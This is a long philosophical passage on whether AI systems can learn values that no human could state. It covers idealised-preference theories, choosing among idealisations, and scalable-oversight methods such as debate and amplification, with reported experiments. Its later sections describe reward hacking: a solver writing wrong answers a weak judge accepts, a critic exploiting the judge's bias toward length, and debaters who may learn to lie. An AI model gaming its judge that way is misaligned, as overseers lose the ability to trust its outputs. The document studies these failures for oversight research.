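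Kripke's sceptic can also ask which function the brain is computing. If a person approves of revenge, their brain might be computing one function badly or a different one well, and choosing between these descriptions requires deciding which of the person's verdicts are mistakes. This is easy for counting apples, because people already know what counting is, but they are still looking for the function that corresponds to "right". There may also be several candidates, for instance if hearing the same arguments in a different order would lead a person to a different conclusion.

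Arbital's view therefore explains well what it would mean for an unreachable answer to be correct. If the traveller's mind picks out one function, that function assigns a value to every future, including those she could never understand. But the comparison with apples doesn't show that her mind picks out only one function.

### One viewpoint for every life

Full-information theories need both a definite function and a judge who vividly knows what each option is like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called this approach unworkable, and Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, made a related case. Both mainly argue that no single viewpoint could hold all the experiences the judge would need.

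Suppose a woman could spend her life as a potter who never leaves her valley or as a diplomat who lives in ten capitals. Part of what the potter's life is like is not knowing any other. If she took up pottery after forty years as a diplomat, she would experience it as a retired diplomat making pots. She could try the potter's life first, but then she would begin the diplomat's life with a potter's memories. She would also have thousands of other lives to try, many of which also depend on what the person living them has never known.

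A defender could propose wiping the woman's memory before each life and restoring all her memories at the end, so that every experience is genuine. But she must have some temperament when she finally compares the lives. If she has the potter's patience, the embassies will seem loud and pointless, and if she has the diplomat's restlessness, the valley will seem unbearably dull. Her memories don't help her decide, because she remembers loving each life while she had the temperament that suited it.

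Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limitations that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A person may treasure a friendship partly because she will only have time for a few. A judge who has lived every life is not short of time in this way, and it is unclear why the judge's opinion of that friendship should carry more weight than the person's own.

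This argument threatens the idea of a final judge who has all the information at once, but it is much weaker against some other conditions. It hardly affects the holiday question, since plenty of people have been to both Alaska and Bali and remember both trips well enough to compare them. It also doesn't show that information stops helping. A student who shadows a nurse for a week will probably make a better choice than one who has only watched hospital dramas.

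Full-information theories define the correct answer as what a fully informed judge would say. If no possible being could be that judge, the definition has a serious problem, because the question of what the judge would say may have no answer. By contrast, the best move in chess would exist even if no perfect player could, because the rules of chess determine it.

### Galaxy Joe and the ant

Carlsmith asks what it would be like to meet the judge, if he is possible. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with the best possible galaxy-sized brain. Galaxy Joe shows Carlsmith his ideal world, in which intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny, mirror-like machines. The machines compute something no human has a concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When asked whether it is conscious, he says the closest short answer is no.

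Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies playing in the grass. He understands why puppies are good. Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake. According to the idealising theory, galaxy Joe is right by definition if a suitable process would turn Carlsmith into him. But Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe sees further than he does or is an alien that happens to have started out as him.

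The robot with the slot doesn't raise this problem. Its designers could check whether the galaxy-sized version still wanted paperclips, and if it didn't, they would know something had gone wrong. Nobody can check galaxy Joe's values against Carlsmith's in this way, because according to the theory, galaxy Joe's attitudes are what make things valuable for Carlsmith.

Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of full-information theories to two intuitions, one about motivation and one about knowledge, and argues against trying to satisfy both with a single theory. The two can conflict, as in the case of Galaxy Joe. His opinion seems worth having because he knows everything, but for the same reason it may no longer move the person it is supposed to guide.

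Carlsmith then asks what an ant would value if it had full information. One could add knowledge and intelligence to an ant until it was as clever as galaxy Joe, but it seems odd to think the result would have much authority over what is good for the ant. He asks the same about a dog. Someone deciding whether to put her dog down would not want to ask the galaxy-brained being the dog could have become. If the procedure is worthless for ants and doubtful for dogs, a defender has to explain why it works for people.

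A fairly good explanation is that people already ask what they would think if they knew more, and usually thank a friend who corrects them, whereas an ant has no view about whether a better-informed ant should overrule it. This gives the traveller's informed self a claim on her that no super-ant has on an ant. But the traveller welcomes correction because she understands roughly what it involves, such as learning about her passport, reading a guidebook or sleeping on it. It is much less clear that accepting those corrections means she has agreed to be guided by a mind she couldn't recognise, for reasons she couldn't follow.

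Carlsmith calls the ant example a hazy worry rather than a precise objection, which seems fair, since it doesn't identify a point at which the informed person stops being a good guide. But it does suggest that she has less authority the less she resembles the person she is supposed to speak for. The conditions expected to produce the most complete answer may therefore also be the ones where there is least reason to count the answer as that person's own.

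### What a learner can do with such a target

A learner can still aim at answers that no human could give. It can treat the correct answer as an unknown quantity and estimate it, as it might estimate a digit of pi that no one has calculated. On some questions it can be confident, because every plausible way of extending human values gives the same result. For example, it can conclude without galaxy Joe's help that people would not, on reflection, want a future full of torture.

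When no human could give the correct answer to a question, the learner can't get an example that pairs the question with that answer. The developer therefore can't train the learner on such answers or test it on them. A correct answer that nobody happens to have given can still be collected, as when the developer tells the traveller about her passport and asks her again.

Predicting people's answers to easier questions doesn't show that a learner is right about questions no human could answer. Suppose a developer takes 1,000 questions, gives people every relevant fact and a week to think about each one, and records their answers. Two learners predict all 1,000 answers correctly, but one recommends galaxy Joe's lights over the puppies and the other recommends the puppies. If the learners differ only on questions no human could answer, another million human answers wouldn't distinguish them.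 Like addition and Kripke's deviant functions, they fit the same data, so choosing between them requires an assumption about how human values extend to those questions.

Chess programs don't face this difficulty, although they also estimate answers that nobody can calculate. If a program rates a position as winning, its developers can play the game out many times and see who wins, and in positions with seven pieces or fewer they can look up the exact answer. There is no such check for the lights and the puppies. Even if someone built the world of lights, people couldn't find out by looking at it whether their idealised selves would have approved.

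Irving and Askell accept that any real system will at best approximate reflective equilibrium. But nobody can say how far a learner's estimate is from the right answer if nobody can produce that answer. By contrast, an engineer who uses 3.14 for pi knows that it is off by less than 0.002, because she can calculate pi more precisely.

The learner's probabilities are equally hard to check. A weather forecaster can check a 70% chance of rain by counting how many of a hundred days with that forecast were wet, but when a learner gives galaxy Joe a 70% chance of being right, there is no record of past outcomes to check it against.

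This matters most when the stakes are high. Suppose the world of puppies is worth 10 whether or not galaxy Joe is right, and the world of lights is worth 1,000 if he is right and nothing if he isn't. A learner that maximises expected value will choose the lights whenever it assigns more than a 1% probability to his being right. If one developer's learner assigns 2% and another's assigns 0.5%, the first will build the world of lights and the second the world of puppies. No later event will show which estimate was better.

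## Choosing among idealisations

Even a developer who could calculate what any idealised version of a person would say would still have to choose which version to ask. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would convert her too. Her idealised self is an egoist if it has read everything, but an altruist if it has read everything except this novel. The two versions would give opposite answers about whether she should donate her savings, and each would say the other was mistaken.

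The order in which she learns things may matter as much as what she learns. Suppose a famine relief worker's memoir and the novel would each make her immune to the other. Once she has read both, she has the same information whichever came first, but she is an altruist if she started with the memoir and an egoist if she started with the novel. This is called path dependence. Ten books can be read in about 3.6 million different orders. Early critics of Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition added that her mood when she heard one argument could affect which arguments she trusted later.

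If a theorist skips the reading and imagines her knowing everything at once, many different minds would fit that description. Carlsmith suspects that equally good candidates would still value very different things.

Anyone who defines the correct answer as the one an idealised version of the person would give needs a reason to choose one idealised version over another. The reason can't be that the chosen version answers correctly, because the theory defines the correct answer as whatever that version would say. Carlsmith looks for a reason in facts that don't depend on the person's attitudes, in the attitudes she has now, and in the attitudes she would have once idealised. He finds problems with all three.

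### A procedure that doesn't depend on her attitudes

Full information is the most attractive idealisation, partly because an informed person doesn't make mistakes about how to get what she wants. The traveller who says Bali makes this kind of mistake, and Carlsmith suspects that too much of idealisation's appeal comes from such cases.

Facts are less help when a person's values conflict. Carlsmith's character Giovanni believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He can't consistently hold all three beliefs, and he couldn't work out which one to give up from any facts about suits, ponds or charities.

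A second argument for full information is that someone who knows everything has no facts left to learn, so anything still undecided is up to her. This explains why no further fact could correct her, but not why she could reach only one conclusion. A fully informed Giovanni could decide that he owes far more to distant children or that distance matters after all. Carlsmith thinks followers of Hume should have expected this. If a person can't work out what to want for its own sake from what she knows now, she won't be able to by learning more.

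The procedure therefore also needs a way to resolve conflicts, and there are many to choose from. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay by the research organisation Forethought on whether people will come to share the same values, describes several "free parameters" that someone would have to set. They include how to resolve inconsistent preferences, how much weight to give intuitions relative to simple principles, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far the person may move from her starting views.

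A theorist could borrow these settings from subjects where researchers can check their answers. Physicists, for example, prefer simple theories, and this seems to work well for them. But if it works because the truth in physics is often simple, that reason doesn't apply to a subject with no independent truth. A physicist couldn't show that someone who keeps her intuitions over a simpler theory is making a mistake.

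Adding more people to the procedure raises the same difficulty. Some proposals have many copies of the person debate, trade and vote, but their supporters rarely say which voting rule the copies should use. If they mean the best rule, they need to explain what makes it best without relying on anybody's values.

### The procedure she endorses now

The developer could instead ask the person how she would like to be improved. Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for what an advanced AI system should pursue, partly takes this approach, since it refers to what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. Arbital also uses conditions the person would endorse to distinguish valid arguments from those that merely change her mind. The standard then remains her own, which was the reason for starting from her preferences.

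She may not have a single view about it, however. On Monday she might trust a version of herself who had thought alone for a century, and on Tuesday one who had spent the century arguing with her friends. Telling her to choose between them by the best procedure is like telling a club that can't agree on a voting rule to vote on it using the best rule. Some defenders seem to assume that everyone already has a plan for working out their own values, and that idealisation only means carrying it out. Few people have an explicit plan, and if what she would choose depends on the weather or her breakfast, it is hard to say she has an implicit one.

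It is unclear why a person's views about the idealisation procedure should overrule her other wants. In Carlsmith's example, Harriet has a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail and wishes she didn't. Most people would expect an improved Harriet to lose the sadism and keep the wish. But both are desires, and one being about the other doesn't obviously give it more authority. Someone brought up to be ashamed of his affectionate nature may wish he felt less affection, and few people would call him improved if he got his wish. Harriet's case is easier because her sadism presumably conflicts with much else she cares about, and that conflict is a better reason to remove it than her wish alone.

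The person may also endorse a bad procedure. Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have told a superintelligence to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. Arbital proposes that they specify a way of improving on their own views instead. But they could have got that wrong too, for example by asking only what their best generals would conclude after a thousand years of discussion.

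Forethought points out that many people might accept only a process of reflection that can't overturn a favourite commitment, such as a religion or environmentalism, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. If the right procedure is whichever one a person endorses now, such a choice can't be a mistake.

She can be more flexible and judge the procedure by its results. If it would make her stop valuing loyalty to her friends, she can treat that as a reason to distrust it. Carlsmith thinks people do reason like this. But she is then using all her present attitudes to decide whether to accept the procedure's results, and the procedure was supposed to resolve the conflicts among those attitudes.

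### The procedure her ideal self would endorse

A developer can't choose an idealisation procedure by consulting her ideal self, because she would first have to choose a procedure to produce that self. This problem affects a natural objection to a bad choice of procedure, which is that she wouldn't want it if she had thought about it more. The objection suggests using the procedure her ideal self would endorse.

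A less demanding rule would accept any procedure that the resulting person endorses, but this rules out very little. It would accept both procedures in the example of the novel. If the woman reads it, she is glad because she thinks it opened her eyes, and if she avoids it, she is glad because she thinks it would have corrupted her. The rule would also accept brainwashing that made her care only about paperclips, if the brainwasher also made her describe the experience as seeing the light.

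The rule has some use as a filter. If a process leaves the person wishing it had never happened, that counts against the process. But a thorough brainwashing is more likely to pass than an honest process that leaves her with doubts.

Extra supervision doesn't give the theorist a natural place to stop either. Suppose the correct answer is what ten copies of the person would conclude after a thousand years, provided that another ten copies, given a thousand years to examine each step, would approve it. Carlsmith asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, a billion years or another layer of checking. An engineer can stop when the result is good enough for the job. Stopping is harder to justify for the theorist, because in the theory the output determines what is valuable for this person. If a longer process would give a different output, the arbitrary choice of a thousand years determines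 what she ought to want.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Choosing a procedure would be much easier if the developer had a test for whether a change of mind improves a person or merely alters her. The developer could then allow only the improvements.

Carlsmith discusses one proposal, which is to ask whether the process would have worked with any content. Suppose an orator draws one side of a question from a hat and persuades 90% of his audience whichever side he draws. A listener's agreement is then evidence of how persuasive he is, but not of which side is right. A pattern of pixels that could make a viewer believe anything would also fail this test.

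But some ordinary attachments also fail the test. A woman who loves her home town would probably have loved a different one if she had grown up there, and the same goes for people's love for their families. Hardly anyone thinks an idealisation should remove these attachments as products of manipulation. The novel, however, passes the test because its content makes people egoists, and a cookbook with the same cover would not have that effect.

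The test also loses much of its justification when applied to values. The usual objection to the orator is that his success has no connection with the truth. That is a good objection when he is talking about vaccines, but his critic needs a different one when he is talking about what to value for its own sake, if there is no independent truth about that.

Another test is whether the process relies on falsehoods or bad reasoning. This would exclude an orator who persuades his audience that two plus two is five, and many of the tricks that chatbots trained on approval learn. But the novel contains no falsehoods, so it passes this test too.

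A third possible test is whether an influence would still work if it were disclosed. Advertisers who rely on subliminal images would presumably do worse if they announced them, whereas a doctor who explains why she is recommending an operation loses nothing. However, the altruist already knows what the novel will do to her, and by hypothesis it would still work. Carlsmith gives a similar case of a machine that produces intense bliss. People who spend time in it regularly come to believe that such bliss is the highest good, because their brains receive a very strong reward. They may know exactly how the machine works. Travel, good food and love also change what people value by rewarding them, so it is hard to say whether the machine's users have learned something or become addicted.

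The developer could let the person veto any influence in advance. This would protect the altruist from the novel and keep her out of the machine. It would also protect a man who refuses to read about how farms treat animals because he suspects he would stop eating meat. Many people would say he is avoiding an insight, but the altruist could be avoiding one too.

Using several tests together would exclude most hypnotists and liars, but it would not settle how to treat the novel. Two people who agree on every fact about how the novel works can still disagree about whether reading it is an education, and their disagreement is partly about whether egoism is a mistake.

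### The case for convergence

None of this would matter much if every reasonable procedure eventually led to the same answers, because the developer could then choose any of them.

There are good reasons to expect some convergence. Many moral disagreements turn out to be about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better information could resolve their disagreement. People with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Unconnected societies have also reached similar rules against theft and murder, perhaps because any group of people living together needs them. People often revise their moral views for reasons that their earlier selves would have accepted, which suggests that reflection moves views in a consistent direction.

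Philosophy's slow progress may also be due more to the limits of human brains than to the questions themselves. Nick Bostrom compares the best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. AI systems that reason much better might settle questions that have divided people for centuries.

Forethought finds these arguments weaker than they look. Health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so people can agree about them without sharing goals. Suppose one person thinks only pleasure matters and another thinks only satisfying preferences does. Today they would both vote for better hospitals. With enough technology, the first might want to fill the world with undifferentiated bliss, leaving hardly anyone with a preference to satisfy, and the second would regard that as a disaster.

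People have also done very little reflecting so far, so the closeness of their views now is weak evidence of where they will end up. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot. Two walkers whose directions differ by ten degrees will be less than two metres apart after ten metres, but about 17 miles apart after a hundred miles.

History is hard to interpret for similar reasons. According to the World Values Survey, societies move from traditional towards secular values as they industrialise, and later place more weight on self-expression. This might be moral progress that will continue. Forethought suggests it could also be a single wave that happened to start in the West, an effect of industrial economies, or a result of countries needing to trade with each other. People who hold modern values will naturally think history has moved in the right direction.

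Discussion experiments could provide more direct evidence, but agreement within a single group is hard to interpret, because its members may have found better reasons, learned the same facts, or wanted to avoid a quarrel. A more informative experiment would give the same question to many separate groups and record each person's answer privately some months later. Agreement between groups that had never met would support convergence, while a different consensus in each group would suggest path dependence. Even a favourable result from a weekend of discussion would cover only the early part of the reflection that an idealisation assumes.

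Most of Forethought's argument is about different people. Idealisations of one person start from the same memories, temperament and attachments, so there is more reason to hope that they will agree. But the procedure's free parameters apply to one person as much as to many. In Carlsmith's example, the altruist and the egoist are idealisations of the same woman, and they diverge when one of them opens the novel.

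Someone choosing among idealisation procedures might think that she loses nothing by assuming the good ones converge. If they all agree, she would be foolish to ignore them. If they don't, no answer is better than any other, so following one of them does no harm. A commenter on Carlsmith's argument replies that this works only for someone who has no firm values yet. Someone who is certain that friendship matters can lose something she now cares about if following an arbitrary procedure leads her to stop valuing friendship.

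### Moral views in a different setting

Wei Dai has a more basic doubt about convergence. He thinks many AI researchers assume that everyone, like a moral philosopher, suspects they are confused about morality and is eager to reason their way out of the confusion. In his view, most people acquire moral views largely by competing for status within a group, and the views that earn status vary from group to group. If he is right, people's moral views may change when they move to a different social setting.

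One of Forethought's examples fits this account. The Mormon Church defended polygamy on religious grounds until the United States government put the Church under intense pressure. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A change in outside pressure seems to have eventually changed what people sincerely believed.

This is awkward for idealisation, because every procedure places the person in some social setting. She might deliberate alone, among copies of herself or among philosophers, and each setting would reward different opinions. Another comment on Carlsmith's argument gives the example of people who devote their lives to fighting poverty, who are often driven by a sense of emergency. In an idealised environment nobody is poor and there is unlimited time, so someone deliberating there may never develop that commitment,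 and might care more about the details of a distant utopia. It is hard to say whether the calm has cleared her mind or removed something she needed in order to see the problem.

Wei Dai also worries about what people will ask AI systems to do. In a group that admires certainty, someone who asks for help becoming more moral may partly mean that she wants fewer doubts. A system that used the procedure she endorsed would then help her stop reflecting.

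One reply to him is that competition for status affects only the values people profess, while their real values are largely genetic and stay the same. If true, this would answer his objection to convergence, but the commenter who proposed it gave little evidence. Another reply is that a system should extrapolate only a person's moral reasoning and leave out the influence of status. But the system would first have to tell the two apart, which the person may not be able to do herself. If status accounts for most of her moral views, there may be too little left to extrapolate.

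### Acting when the idealisations disagree

An AI system may have to act before anyone has found a reason to prefer one idealisation over another. Suppose a woman asks the system to help her decide whether to move back to her parents' town (A), take a job abroad (B) or stay where she is (C). The system works out how three improved versions of her would rank these options.

| Improved version | First | Second | Third |
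|---|---|---|---|
| Knows all the facts and has thought alone | A | B | C |
| Has brought her principles and judgements into agreement | B | A | C |
| Has argued it through with copies of herself | A | C | B |

All three versions rank A above C. They disagree about A and B, and about B and C.

The most cautious policy is to act only on what all the idealisations agree on. The system would advise her not to stay if she could move to her parents' town, and would give no advice about the job abroad. Carlsmith gives the best reason for this policy, which is that even modest agreement can rule out a lot, such as a life devoted to eating as many bricks as possible.

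The drawback is that the system often can't give advice, and the lack of advice has consequences. If her parents' town stops being an option, the system can't help her choose between the job and staying, and she will stay unless she acts. The agreement is also fragile. Adding a fourth version who ranked C first would remove the only advice the system had, so the advice depends heavily on who decides which versions to include.

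The system can also let her make a series of choices that leaves her worse off according to all three versions. Suppose she has moved to her parents' town (A) and the job abroad (B) comes up. The system doesn't object to her taking it, because one version prefers B to A. A year later she considers returning to where she started (C), and again it doesn't object, because one version prefers C to B. If she returns, she will have gone from A to C, although all three versions prefer A. The system can prevent this if it remembers the options she has given up and warns her against any option that all three versions rank below one of those.

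A system that needs an answer every time could give each version one vote. A then beats B by two votes to one and C by three to none, so the system recommends A. But equal weighting is itself a choice, and B beats A if the system gives the second version more than half of the total weight. The result can also depend on what the system counts as a separate version. There are many ways to bring principles and judgements into agreement, and if the system counted three of them separately and all three favoured B, B would beat A by three votes to two.

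Votes also don't measure how much each version cares. The system could ask each version to score the options from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). A would get 10 from the first version, 10 from the third and something above 0 from the second, for a total above 20. B would get 10 from the second, less than 10 from the first and 0 from the third, for a total below 20. A therefore wins whatever scores the versions give to their middle options.

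That result depends on giving all three versions the same scale, which assumes that the choice matters equally to each. If the second version thought far more was at stake than the others did, her scale might run from 0 to 50, and B could win. The system has no common unit for comparing their scales. Weighting always produces a recommendation, but whoever sets the weights and scales must therefore decide how far to trust each version, which the procedures left open.

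The system could also tell the woman that all three versions would rather she moved to her parents' town than stayed, explain why they disagree about the job, and let her decide. Carlsmith similarly suggests that people treat their idealised selves as advisers instead of authorities. When a friend of his was distressed that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith replied that the friend was free to reject that self and the procedure that produced it.

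On this view, a person choosing between A and B is partly creating her values, as someone torn between two careers does when she commits to one. Carlsmith admits he hasn't fully worked this out. Such a choice doesn't feel like tossing a coin, and people who make one still hope they aren't making a terrible mistake. If no standard exists until they choose, it is hard to explain what the mistake would be.

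This policy also gives the final decision to the person whose limited knowledge and patience were the reason for idealising. She may choose the job because the system described it last, or because she has just argued with her mother. She can't decide thousands of such questions a year, and some of the advice may be impossible to explain to her. Forethought compares the task to convincing a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy is important.

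She might also hear all the advice and decide to stay where she is. The system could then reasonably ask whether she understood why all three versions preferred her parents' town. She may answer that she did, but that she, unlike them, would have to live there.

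## Getting closer with answers people can give

The woman who may move back to her parents' town can't meet her improved selves, but she might answer better if someone told her what she had missed, split the question into easier ones or helped her work out what she cares about. Researchers have tried all three kinds of help with real people. They could check whether the help worked on questions of fact, and it sometimes did. It is much harder to say what would count as working when the question is about what people want.

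### The debate about Alaska and Bali

The holiday question comes from the imagined debate in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, where an AI system called Red argues for Alaska, one called Blue argues for Bali, and a human judge decides who wins.

Red opens with Alaska and Blue replies with Bali. If the traveller could reliably choose between them, the debate could end there, but she doesn't know about her passport. Red tells her that it won't arrive in time. A judge who stopped reading here would pick Alaska. Blue then points out that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Red has nothing to add, so Blue wins and the assistant recommends Bali.

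She leaves in ten days, so Red could have won by mentioning her departure date. Irving and Askell accept that answers will get worse if debaters overlook arguments, but they hope misleading the judge will still be a losing strategy when the debaters are evenly matched.

The debate could also have gone differently. Red might object that Bali is far too hot, and Blue might reply that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. If Red then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, Blue can answer that it is January. Most of these statements are about passports or the weather. Only Blue's claim about heat and cold is about what the traveller wants, and the traveller is in a good position to say whether it is true.

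All the possible moves form a tree, and one debate follows a single path through it. The judge can still learn something about the other paths, because a skilled Red would attack the weakest point in Blue's case. If Red attacks the passport and loses, the judge has some reason to think Red would have lost on any other point too. A debate of four moves can therefore replace an argument that nobody has time to read in full.

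Developers would train the two systems against each other, much as they train programs to play Go, and reward them only for winning, not for telling the truth. The method therefore depends on the hypothesis that the best play, meaning the argument a human finds most convincing, produces true and useful answers. The main reason to believe this is that a lie may be easier to expose than to defend. If Blue lies, it has to keep its whole story consistent, and Red needs to find only one false claim that the traveller can check.

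### When the judge is the weak point

Debate can help a judge reach answers she couldn't work out alone. The traveller only needs to see that the passport matters once Red brings it up, even if she wouldn't have thought of it herself.

Hearing arguments can also make a judge's answers worse. Suppose she believes any claim that includes a precise statistic. A friend who argues with her might happen to include a false statistic in one argument out of a hundred, but a system trained to convince her will learn to include one in every argument. In a debate, the other side can tell her the figure is false, but that only helps if she listens. A judge who is biased towards her own group may accept whatever supports the bias and dismiss the rebuttal, and then the winning strategy for both debaters is to appeal to that bias.

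Irving and Askell therefore suspect that debate would improve the answers of judges above some threshold of ability and worsen the answers of judges below it. They call this only an intuition, and they don't know whether ordinary people are above the threshold. The threshold might differ from question to question, so someone who judges disputes about passports well could judge arguments about her own family poorly.

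The two researchers also tried a few informal debates between experts. In one, on a question about theoretical computer science, the lay judge sided with the liar because she had misunderstood the question, not because a bias or a trick had swayed her. The honest debater never realised she had misunderstood, so never corrected her. In the next debate, the researchers let the judge ask questions.

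### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate can fail even with a good judge if the honest debater can't locate the mistake. Suppose Blue defends Bali with a forecast of how much the traveller would enjoy each trip, built from 100 separate estimates about food, sleep, crowds and so on. Each estimate is 99% likely to be right, and one wrong estimate would make the forecast wrong. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the forecast is probably wrong even though every part looks sound.

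Red may be sure that the total is wrong without knowing which estimate is wrong. If only one estimate is wrong and the judge can check only one, Red has to guess, with a one in a hundred chance of finding it. The judge could instead let Red win by arguing that there must be a mistake somewhere, but then Red could defeat any long argument, including a correct one.

Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. Blue may not know where the flaw is either, so being honest about its own reasoning wouldn't reveal it. In a 2025 theoretical paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a version of debate meant to avoid this problem. In their version, one AI breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true.

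### Splitting the question

Iterated amplification, from which debate developed, is the practical counterpart of HCH. A person divides a hard question into easier ones. To decide whether a patient's injury amounts to medical malpractice, for example, she might ask what the surgeon did, what a competent surgeon would have done, whether the difference caused the injury, and what the law requires. An AI assistant answers each question, and she combines the answers into a verdict. Developers then train a new assistant to reach that verdict directly, and she uses it to take on harder questions.

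Splitting a question into ten parts three times over, as in the HCH example, leaves 1,000 small questions to answer. In a debate about the same question, the two sides narrow their disagreement until they reach one of the 1,000, and the judge only has to settle that one. This is less work, but it relies on the debaters going to the part that matters. Amplification doesn't rely on that choice because every small question gets answered, but a mistake in any of those answers can spread to the final one.

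The research organisation Ought has had teams of people split questions into smaller ones and combine the answers, so researchers can learn how well people do this before AI systems are involved. The method seems to work best for questions of fact. The traveller could hand over all the questions about flights and passports, but she would still have to weigh the beach against the glaciers herself, and splitting that choice into smaller questions may not make it easier.

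### Tests with an answer key

Experimenters can measure whether debate helps only if they know the answers and the judges don't. The wrong answers also have to be plausible, and the judges need something they can check. As Irving and Askell point out, nobody could usefully debate the result of a coin toss that only the debaters had seen.

The usual baseline is consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer and the judge can question it. Experimenters assign the AI the wrong answer half the time. This makes consultancy easier to beat, because an ordinary assistant would presumably be right more often. A method that beats consultancy protects people from a persuasive adviser who may be wrong, but it might not be better than an honest adviser.

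Early results were mixed. In 2022, one or two rounds of argument did not help people answer difficult reading-comprehension questions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that debate helped both human judges and weaker AI judges, who couldn't see the text that the debaters could consult. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

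The same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested AI judges on a much wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. On tasks where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

Two later experiments took account of what the judges already believed. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of them. These participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds of questions and arguments, in 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used questions about little-known developments in science and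 technology. They divided 507 participants among five conditions, and each participant judged one question. About half started with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

| Subject | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
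| Science and technology | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science and technology | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, consultancy did the most damage when a judge was already right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Only about half of those judges kept their correct answer. Debate also helped sceptics, raising their accuracy from 62.0% to 69.0%. Consultancy raised it to 64.3%, but the difference between the two methods could have been due to chance.

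In the second experiment, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. If they had forgotten their earlier beliefs and guessed between the two options, they would have got half of the questions right, so debate left them only about eight points above guessing. Their confidence was still useful, because 75% of the judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right, though these were only about a quarter of all judgements.

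Groups of participants were no more accurate after discussing a debate with each other, going from 63.0% correct to 62.2%. The weighted vote was more accurate, but Carro and colleagues calculated it afterwards from individual answers instead of running a separate experiment.

They also gave the debates to AI judges, and one result looks very much like amplification. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when they told it to hold a true belief about the subject, and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when they told it to hold a false one. But several other models improved in both cases, and a model told to hold a belief may only be role-playing. Claude's result is therefore weak evidence about people, though it is the pattern a threshold would produce.

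### Debaters who train to win

The AI debaters in those two experiments were ordinary models instructed to argue. Irving and Askell had warned that such tests can make honesty look like the winning strategy when, with practice, the debaters would have learned to lie successfully.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained their debaters. One AI solved mathematics problems, a critic argued that the solution was wrong, and a weaker AI judged. Without the critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when it trained on the true answers.

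In early runs, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting objections to 150 words, though objections sometimes needed more space. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers impose restrictions like this one. They could see the exploit because they had the correct answers. They would not have had correct answers to reveal it for difficult value judgements, which they list among the tasks that most need a method like debate.

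Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An AI system may easily know more than the traveller about passports, but it is much less clear whether it could know more than she does about how she weighs heat against glaciers. If it doesn't, a debate about her preferences may add nothing.

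### Helping people reflect

Debate supplies arguments about the options. Other researchers have tried to help people work out their own view first.

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had 21 people watch a character gather apples in a simple computer world divided into orchards with different owners. Participants told a chatbot whether the character was behaving respectfully and why. The chatbot guessed which features mattered to them, such as staying in one's own orchard, and suggested others they might consider. Participants who changed their minds could go back over their earlier comments. Afterwards, they each labelled 50 new scenes.

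A language model then predicted each person's labels. It scored 68% when given the whole conversation and 59% when given only the person's comments on the examples. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should harm when it couldn't avoid harming someone. The model scored 65% with the whole conversation and 53% with only the comments, a difference that was barely statistically significant. A small neural network given 30 of each person's labels, but no conversation, scored 79%.

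These scores measure agreement with the labels each person gave afterwards. They don't measure correctness, since nobody checked the labels against anything else, or stability, since participants labelled the scenes only once. In interviews, several people said that the examples or the chatbot's suggestions had broadened their idea of respect, which is some evidence of endorsement but also a reason for caution. If the chatbot persuaded a participant to care about litter, she would have labelled the scenes accordingly, and a model given the conversation would have scored well by predicting those labels.

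*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang et al., 2026) introduces a system that shows people the choices behind an answer. Someone who asks whether to fear death must first say whether she thinks death is annihilation or a transition, and different choices lead to different answers. She can go back at any point to see where another choice would have led.

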